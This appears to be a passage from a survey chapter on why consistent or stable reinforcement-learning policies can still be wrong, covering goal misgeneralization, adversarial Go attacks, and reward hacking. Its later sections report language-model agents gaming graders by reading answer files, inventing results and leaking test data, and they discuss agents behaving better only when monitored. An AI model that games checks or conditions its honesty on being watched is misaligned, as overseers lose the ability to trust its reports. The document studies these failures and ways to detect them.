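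The drawback is that the guarantee stays weak for a long time. With 1,000 thresholds, 95% confidence and 60% coverage, the bound after 30,000 questions allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 12 percentage points. Reducing this to 1.2 points takes 3 million questions. Error rates in the experiments were much lower than the bound allows. In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, the error rate was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention.

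The system also learns from errors it has already made, which is acceptable for trivia questions but not for an agent whose mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee covers only the questions that arrive, not those that would have arrived if the system had abstained differently. For a robot, a threshold can perform well in the states it encounters even though another threshold would have kept the robot out of difficult states.

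#### From an average to a single state

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of decisions. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from two data sets and set a single target error rate of 10%. The error rate was 5–7% on the easier set and 16–21% on the harder one. When the harder questions made up 80% of the total, the overall rate was still above the target, at 11–14%, after 60,000 questions.

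Setting a separate threshold for each group can reduce these differences. With a single threshold, Singh and colleagues' robot met its 5% limit in only 71% of splits when handling ketchup. With one threshold per task, it met the limit in at least 93% of splits on every task, but overall coverage fell from 80% to 74%. Each group also needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 decisions for a 5% limit.

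A separate guarantee for each state would require at least 19 labeled decisions per state, or 19 × 500 = 9,500 in Taxi. But a fixed, deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so all 19 labels for that state would be the same. One label is enough to show whether the action is correct, which makes a statistical guarantee for that state unnecessary.

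## Policies that are consistent and wrong

A stability score misleads most when a policy makes the same mistake throughout a region of states. In the earlier example on a line, the policy that switched actions at 0.60 instead of 0.50 was wrong throughout the small region between those points. Trained networks can be wrong across much larger regions, often because training did not favor the right rule over a wrong one.

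Suppose every training trip in Taxi began with the passenger on Red. "Drive to the passenger and pick them up" and "drive to Red and pick up" would earn the same reward. A taxi that learned the second rule would attempt a pickup on Red wherever the passenger was waiting. With four possible waiting squares and four destinations, it would take this action in 16 states, and the pickup would be illegal in 12 of them. The correct rule attempts a pickup on Red in only four states, so the wrong rule looks more stable because its region of identical actions is larger.

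A policy can also ignore an important feature because another feature was enough to earn the reward in training. If a state is unlike anything in training, its neighbors usually are too, so the network may respond to all of them in the same inappropriate way.

Checking more neighboring states adds little evidence of reliability when a policy's errors share a cause. Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of error in each of ten neighboring states. If the errors were independent, the policy would be wrong in all ten only about once in 170,000 times. If one shared flaw causes all the errors, the policy is wrong in all ten 30% of the time, and the same would be true of a thousand neighbors affected by that flaw.

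### The agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this kind of error. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the end reliably.

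The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The average score can hide the problem, because a randomly placed coin is often on the agent's route. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

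Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates the agent's future reward. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic and the policy had learned different wrong goals, and neither responded to the coin.

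According to Langosco and colleagues, such a failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not afterward. They expect agents to learn the other goal when it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, agents earned points by opening chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, agents that had trained where keys were scarce collected far more than they could use.

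A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), studies how many training levels must distinguish the right goal from a wrong one for training to succeed. In its mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner. If total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels have the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average reward can therefore end with this policy. In experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share of levels that distinguished the two goals reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in a third.

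Agents that pursue the wrong goal can also behave very coherently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair.

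Training had not determined how the agents should choose between two objects. Yet a single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first round of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object did not have. An agent's choices can therefore be largely consistent across hundreds of new situations without reflecting its most recent training goal.

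It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues found that color mattered more to an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

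KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits. With 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to an attacker. With ten million visits, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect.

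In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly first, but in a typical one, an operator comparing the estimates from move to move would have seen almost perfect consistency until it was too late.

KataGo even has a built-in form of neighborhood averaging. A Go board has eight rotations and reflections, all strategically equivalent. By default, KataGo runs its network on a random selection of these versions of the current position and averages the resulting move probabilities. This can cancel errors that depend on the board's orientation, but it didn't prevent the blunders. If the network misevaluates a ring of stones in every orientation, the average will be wrong too. Similarly, the comparisons of rotated chess boards by Fluri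 and colleagues can't detect an error that is the same in every orientation.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer network, even though the network used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that network when it used 4,096 visits.

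*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One defense alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer.

| Defended system | New attack | Search visits | Attacker's win rate |
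|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This was a new weakness, while the other attacks were variations on the original one. People see these variations as minor and about equally easy to defend against, but the networks didn't generalize well from one to another.

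The defenses increased the compute needed for a successful attack, and defending against any one fixed attacker took little compute. But none of the defenses in these 2024 tests withstood a newly trained attacker. Fixing the errors that testers have found can leave the policy wrong in much of the surrounding region of states.

### When the answer should have changed

Researchers have also measured undersensitivity in image classifiers. For *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can reconstruct an image from its internal values. They combined the values that determine one image's classification with all the other values from a second image. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network's accuracy was similar to that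 of common classifiers, so its ordinary test results didn't reveal the problem.

A model can also be too stable within a small neighborhood. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for handwritten digits that first turns every pixel either black or white. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5, a faint stroke at 0.45 disappears. The classifier resists small changes in brightness very well, but it may label a digit as a 1 when a person would read it as a 4.

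To find such cases automatically, the researchers took an image of one digit and looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the first image to resemble the second while staying within a set distance. Forty people judged the results. They saw a new digit in 55% of cases when the attack could change a limited number of pixels (about 26 on average) by any amount, and in 21% when it could change every pixel by up to 0.3.

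Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a model with a certificate. For 87% of test images, its developers had proved that it would keep giving the original, correct label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered images within that limit and compared the model's answers with people's:

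| Altered images | Model agrees with people |
|---|---|
| 100 made automatically | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 12% |

The model matched the *original* label 96% of the time on the automatic set. The 12% figure is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit could turn one digit into another.

Training for stability made this problem worse. When people saw a new digit in an image altered by up to 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a model designed to resist small changes, agreed 8% of the time. Networks trained to be stable within a more cautious radius of 0.2 also did worse than an ordinary network on images altered by 0.3 or more.

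A reinforcement learning agent faces the same difficulty wherever a small change in state should change its action. Suppose a robot moves one meter per step toward a cliff. A step forward is safe at 1.2 meters from the edge and fatal at 0.9 meters. If the robot is certified to choose "forward" everywhere within 0.5 meters of the 1.2-meter mark, it will walk off the cliff from anywhere between 0.7 and 1 meter away. A correct policy can't have a certified radius above 0.2 meters at that mark, so rewarding the robot for a larger one would train it to walk off the cliff.

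A smaller radius would prevent this but would also exclude harmless changes. The robot's decision should change if it moves 0.3 meters toward the edge, but not if it moves several meters *along* it. Ideally, the distance measure would always put states with the same correct answer closer together than states with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new case by copying the answer of its nearest labeled neighbor.

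### Changing what never changed in training

Testing a wider neighborhood of states helps only if it includes changes that should affect the agent's actions. In CoinRun, adding slight noise to every pixel doesn't move the coin. Moving the coin is a better test, but a probe that counts unchanged actions as a good sign would then give a higher score to an agent that ignores the coin. The tester needs a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the action should change when the state changes. For instance, an agent should turn around when the coin is directly behind it.

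Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a mouse agent on 122 levels that had the same walls and starting position and differed only in where the cheese was, then mapped the agent's reward for each cheese location. The map shows directly where the agent fails, but it uses the true reward and doesn't depend on whether the agent behaves consistently.

Designers can prevent the error by making the same changes during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another CoinRun experiment, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location until the goal could appear across quite a large region.

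All this requires someone to think of the right feature to vary. Moving a coin is an obvious idea, but Go players had used KataGo for years before anyone, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploited its blind spot for rings of stones. A readable policy can help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The agent had trained in a small grid world where the goal and the lava never moved, and the tree showed that it hadn't learned to look for the goal in general. A network that plays Go is much harder to read than a tree like this.

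Another option is to automate the search for situations that reveal a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that favor levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret on those levels, so the methods show it more of them. In the corner game, all of these methods produced the right goal when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner, while ordinary training failed at that share.

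These training methods worked less well when revealing levels were extremely rare. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible reward was wrong. The methods also need the reward to be correct in those rare levels, so they can't correct an agent whose designers rewarded the wrong thing.

### Recognizing unfamiliar states

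Asking for help in unfamiliar states, as Plaut and colleagues' agents do, works only if the agent can recognize those states. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin at the end of each level, and the expert was a second agent trained with coins in random places. The first agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty by any of five measures. This rule is similar to abstaining on unstable decisions.

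Across 1,000 levels, asking for help improved results compared with never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin, and mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. At the same rate of requests, asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures to decide when to ask, probably because random requests came early enough for the expert to help.

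A detector that compares each state with those seen in training did better when it used the agent's internal representation than when it used the raw image, where the coin takes up very few pixels. Even then, it only matched asking at random.

To find out why, the researchers trained two idealized helpers on the test levels themselves. The first received the raw image, and it asked for help on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation, and it asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. This second helper had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. The agent apparently didn't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that relies on the agent's internal state could detect that the coin had moved.

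Detectors of this kind are therefore more useful for changes that a network detects but hasn't learned to handle than for changes to anything it has learned to ignore, which they miss. Using confidence as a warning signal has a similar weakness. A rule that triggered a request for help whenever KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell below 90% would typically not have done so until the ring was almost lost.

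### Comparing separately trained agents

Both "go to the coin" and "go to the end" fit every training level in CoinRun. El-Yaniv and Wiener's method of unanimous agreement would therefore abstain if the coin were moved, provided both rules were among those it considered. The usual approximation of this method is an ensemble of agents trained from different random starts.

An ensemble can expose mistakes that vary by chance between training runs, but Langosco and colleagues got the same CoinRun error from repeated runs. The learning algorithm evidently favors one of the two rules, so the agents in an ensemble can all agree even though the training data don't determine which rule is correct.

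Using agents from different developers may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues' attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the attacker still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. A human expert who had studied the attack used it to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have beaten several more programs the same way. Because the vision transformer has a similar weakness, Tseng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training by self-play, which all these programs share.

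Comparisons are more informative when the agents' training differed in a relevant way. Brown and Young found that reversing the order of two training stages could substantially change an agent's preferences when the two goals shared a feature. In CoinRun, an agent trained with coins in random places would act differently from the original agent as soon as the original ran past a coin. That difference alone wouldn't show which agent was right, and a designer who knew to randomize the coins for the second agent could have done so for the first.

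## Policies trained on the wrong reward

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct, but designers can also choose the wrong reward. A proxy reward is the reward used in training, which may differ from what the designers want. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. A policy that does this may be optimal for its training reward, like the taxi that was rewarded for a drop-off on any marked square. It can therefore be stable, confident and well calibrated about that reward while failing to do what the designers want.

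Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points when its camera detects no dirt. The energy penalty is 4 points for sweeping the dirt up and 1 point for covering it with a rug. The owner wants the dirt gone, so a covered floor is worth nothing to them.

| Action | Value under the proxy | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 6 | 6 |
| Cover | 9 | −1 |

Suppose also that both kinds of value change by at most 5 points per meter the robot moves. The action gap under the proxy is 3, so the influence radius is 3 / (2 × 5) = 0.3 meters, and within that distance covering is provably the best action according to the proxy. The gap under the owner's values is 7, so the radius is 0.7 meters, and within that distance sweeping is provably the best action according to the owner's values.

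A conformal threshold has the same limitation. Suppose the robot covers the dirt in all 199 calibration decisions. Its stability scores are the same whether the proxy or the owner labels those decisions. If the labels come from the proxy, there are no errors, and the threshold lets the robot act every time. If they come from the owner, all 199 decisions are errors, and a 5% target lets the robot act on at most nine of them.

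Choosing a better proxy reduces this risk but rarely removes it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If the agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Otherwise, some change of policy improves the proxy while lowering the true reward, although training may not find it. More useful unhackable pairs exist if the agent is limited to deterministic policies or a finite list of policies.

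### The boat that circled

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats, but their score comes from hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its laps to hit them as they returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

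The targets were a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent toward the real objective. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that they made going in circles the optimal policy. A potential-based shaping reward avoids this because it depends only on changes in some measure of progress. If the agent gains a point for moving forward and loses one for moving back, and later points count as much as early ones, the shaping reward for a full circle adds up to zero.

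Someone who compared one lap with the next would see a well-practiced routine, and would recognize the failure only if they knew the game was supposed to be a race.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine proxy rewards in the Atari game Riverraid and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. Some proxies included the right goals but weighted them wrongly. Others measured a goal by the wrong quantity or in only part of the environment. The researchers trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

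For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, because agents beyond a certain size switched to different behavior. In one simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars into traffic, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that no other cars had to slow down.

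In a hypothetical case, 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows all 21 cars to 22 meters per second, the average speed is 22. If the waiting car stays put and the others drive at 25, the average is 23.8, so stopping earns more reward even though that car never finishes its commute. Staying put is also about as stable as a policy can be, because the car does the same thing in nearby states.

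More training, finer control and better observations also tended to reduce true reward in the simulations where the researchers varied them. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a designer who relied on the correlation could easily have missed the problem.

The choice of true reward is partly a judgment. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a misaligned result because they based the true reward on the patient's expected costs, which the extra insulin raised.

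### How regularly language-model agents hack rewards

Recent benchmarks measure reward hacking in agents built on language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading the grader's files or making up an intermediate result. The table shows how often five of the models took a shortcut in each of four task families.

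| Model | Data processing | Log analysis | Speeding up code | Rebuilding files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 12.1% | 14.0% | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| o3 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| o1 | 4.2% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Apart from ties, all 13 models rank in the same order in every family, so the tendency recurs across these tasks. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero had far more reinforcement learning afterward. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

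The tendency is less consistent across different kinds of shortcut. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds in text-based games. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution file but exploited bugs in the rules in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of trials and a hidden solution in 10%. The researchers conclude that behavior in one setting doesn't predict behavior in another.

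However, the behavior persisted within a single series of games. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. Once a model had used the hidden solution, it almost always did so again.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that train other models. Whether the agents hacked depended on the task, but how they did it depended on the model. Of the 24 recorded hacks by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 22 involved writing training data from test questions.

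*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Seven agents built prediction models from data with a planted flaw that could inflate the public test score. The agents exploited the flaw in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% when the same people or devices appeared in both the training and test data, 72.5% when the test set contained near-copies of training examples, and 16.3% when the data contained nothing to learn.

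These figures also show why consistency is a poor guide here. An agent that hacks in 82.5% of runs on one task and 16.3% on another gets almost the same consistency score on both, although it usually hacks on the first and is usually honest on the second. If each run is scored as honest or not, the outcome-consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues gives (2 × 0.825 − 1)² = 0.42 for the first task and (2 × 0.163 − 1)² = 0.45 for the second.

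Task difficulty also affects how often models hack. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on 20 hard problems in a sandbox that contained no solutions. Nearly every model still searched for one instead of working it out, and these searches recurred across problems but were rare on easy ones. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5's hacking rate rose from 0% to 1.2% on harder versions of the tasks, and none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking in more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that the behavior had moved to harder tasks.

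### When consistency is the reward

In all these cases, stability was a side effect of training. Some methods reward it directly. Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions without known answers, often as follows:

1. The model answers a question many times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. Each attempt earns 1 point if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.
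4. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the process repeats.

This often works at first, because common answers are right more often than rare ones. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter math model this way, with 32 attempts per problem. On two of three training sets, its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a model trained with correct answers. On all three, its peak accuracy on separate test problems was roughly double its accuracy before training.

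On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for the reward, since all 32 attempts earn the full point if they all give the same answer.

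*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) measured such a collapse in a smaller model. Average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every question, which was correct for about 2.4% of them.

A model trained on the wrong reward may still be able to solve the problems it gets wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0, and it received the full reward both times.

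#### Why wrong answers become stable

More votes don't fix a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with a probability at least γ above one half, the majority of *m* votes is wrong with a probability of at most

exp(−2*m*γ²).

The bound on how often a majority vote is wrong when the model is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ also limits how often the vote is right when that probability is at most 1/2 − γ. With 301 votes and γ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24%. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore almost always gets a correct label, while one that is right 40% of the time gets a wrong label at least 99.76% of the time. In both cases, repeating the vote would almost always give the same label.

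Training then reinforces whichever answer is most frequent. In a common version of the algorithm, the size of each update depends on how many standard deviations an attempt's reward is from the group's average. If 31 of 32 attempts give the same answer, each of the 31 gets a weight of about +0.18 and the other gets −5.6, even if it is the only correct one. *JURY-RL* (2026) proves that, as agreement grows, the positive weight on majority attempts shrinks to zero and the negative weight on the others grows without limit.

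When two answers start nearly tied, chance can decide which one wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the runner-up overtakes the initial leader in 30% of training runs because of random variation in the early votes. They call a question decided once one answer has a probability of 95%. Among the 1,792 decided questions in the sets they kept training on for 300 steps, no winner later lost its lead. A tester who saw only the finished model would find it almost perfectly consistent and would not know that a few early samples may have determined the answer.

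Majority votes are still often useful as rewards. One explanation, described by Hwang and colleagues, is that errors on different questions push the network in different directions and partly cancel out. They don't cancel when they push in the same direction, as when the network learns to answer "1" to every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when such rewards can replace checked answers, and describes it as unsettled when label-free training works.

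#### Fixes

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small labeled set. Holding out 1% of the training data with correct answers was enough.
- Take the labels from a fixed copy of the original model, so that they can't drift as training proceeds.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. This greatly delayed the collapse, even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

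The first remedy adds outside information about correctness. The second prevents the feedback loop but keeps every mistake in the original labels. The third works for longer because the majority is more often right on easy problems, so it helps least on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

Later methods differ in the same way. The method in *Don't Peek at the Answer* stops the reward from directly reinforcing the words of the final answer, which kept accuracy close to that of training with correct labels. Wang and colleagues' method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 tests. They note that it can't detect when a decisive majority is wrong. The method in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to intervene before the correct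 answer disappears from the votes. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses external tools to check answers and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. In JURY-RL, the vote only selects a candidate answer, which is rewarded only if it passes a proof check. Extra weight in the vote can overturn a wrong majority only if some attempts gave the right answer, whereas a proof check can deny the reward even when every attempt gave the same wrong answer. Both methods work only on questions that a tool or a proof can settle.

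### A certificate for the most frequent answer

A model's consistency can have a certificate of its own. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a rule for how many times to sample a model before trusting the majority. The rule compares the leading answer with the runner-up and with all other answers combined, and stops when the lead is statistically clear. With probability at least 1 − ε, the answer it returns is the model's mode, the answer the model would give most often over unlimited attempts. The number of samples needed is about

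*N* ≈ 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × ln(1/ε),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two leading answers.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% and other answers 10%. With ε = 5%, certifying the wrong answer takes about 60 samples. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that test-time reinforcement learning multiplies the weight of the most frequent answer. If training triples that weight, the probabilities become 82%, 14% and 5% after rounding, and certifying the same wrong answer takes only about 12 samples.

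The proof is sound, but correctness also requires that the model's most frequent answer be the true one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe the mode as the best prediction relative to the model's own uncertainty. They also find that the mode's lead tends to be smaller on harder math problems. The lead is therefore a useful sign of difficulty, but it can't identify problems where the model strongly favors a wrong answer.

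### What can expose a wrong reward

#### Independent outcome checks

The most direct check measures the intended result in a way that doesn't affect the agent's reward. Prasad and colleagues scored each prediction model on a second, hidden data set without the planted flaw. On tasks that measured prediction error, the median gap between hidden and public scores was 1.005 for runs the judges labeled as hacking and 0.012 for the others. The gap shows how large the inflation was, but it doesn't independently confirm the labels, because the judges had seen the hidden scores.

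An agent can reach a good outcome by cheating. In one of Thaman's examples, an agent copied the correct answers from the grader's files and passed the hidden check. Thaman therefore also logged what the agents did. Measures such as restricting file access and enforcing the required steps reduced shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, with almost no loss of successful work. For many goals, no reliable outcome check exists or the outcome arrives too late. An outcome check is also a proxy for the goal, so it can miss part of what matters.

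#### Tests where the two rewards come apart

A tester can build cases in which the proxy and the intended goal favor different actions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions that contain a hint. The proxy rewards the hinted answer, while the true reward always goes to the correct one. When the hint is wrong, the model's choice shows which reward it follows. Changing the destination would be a similar test for the taxi that earned its 20 points at any marked square.

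To test for shortcuts, someone has to know the intended answer and guess where the proxy might fail. Roth and colleagues' results suggest that passing a test for one shortcut says little about others, and Thaman's suggest that a model that takes no shortcuts on easy tasks may still take them on hard ones. Even for the two models that took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, the data are consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

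#### A trusted policy for comparison

Pan and colleagues tested whether they could detect problematic policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, one known to be acceptable. At regular intervals during a run, they measured the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in the same state. They scored each tested policy by either the average or the range of these differences. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling problematic policies from acceptable ones.

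| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Either score can do well, but neither is reliable on every task, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to use. The samples are also small. The first row has seven problematic and three acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair would move the AUROC by almost 0.05.

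This comparison can detect a policy that is stable and wrong, which a neighborhood probe can't. But it measures only how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so a better policy also looks suspect. It also needs a trusted policy without the same flaw. These experiments used a smaller network trained on the same task, which worked because the smaller networks hadn't yet begun to exploit the proxy.

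#### Monitored and unmonitored versions of a task

A tester can also give an agent the same task with and without signs of monitoring. Monitoring doesn't change which solution is honest, so if the agent takes more shortcuts when it appears to be unobserved, that inconsistency shows that its good behavior depends partly on being watched.

Prasad and colleagues added a rule against invalid shortcuts to half of their runs. With the rule, GPT-5.4's hacking rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but the average across all seven agents fell by only about 6 percentage points and stayed above 50%. The drop for GPT-5.4 shows that instructions can change this behavior, but it doesn't show how the agent would respond to monitoring.

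Finding no difference between the monitored and unmonitored versions is weak evidence of good behavior. The racing boat had no information about monitoring, so it would have circled either way. Gui found that some models recognized they were in a test environment and kept looking for the answer anyway, so they might well behave the same in both versions. The comparison also depends on whether the agent believes the unmonitored version is unmonitored, which a tester may not be able to confirm.
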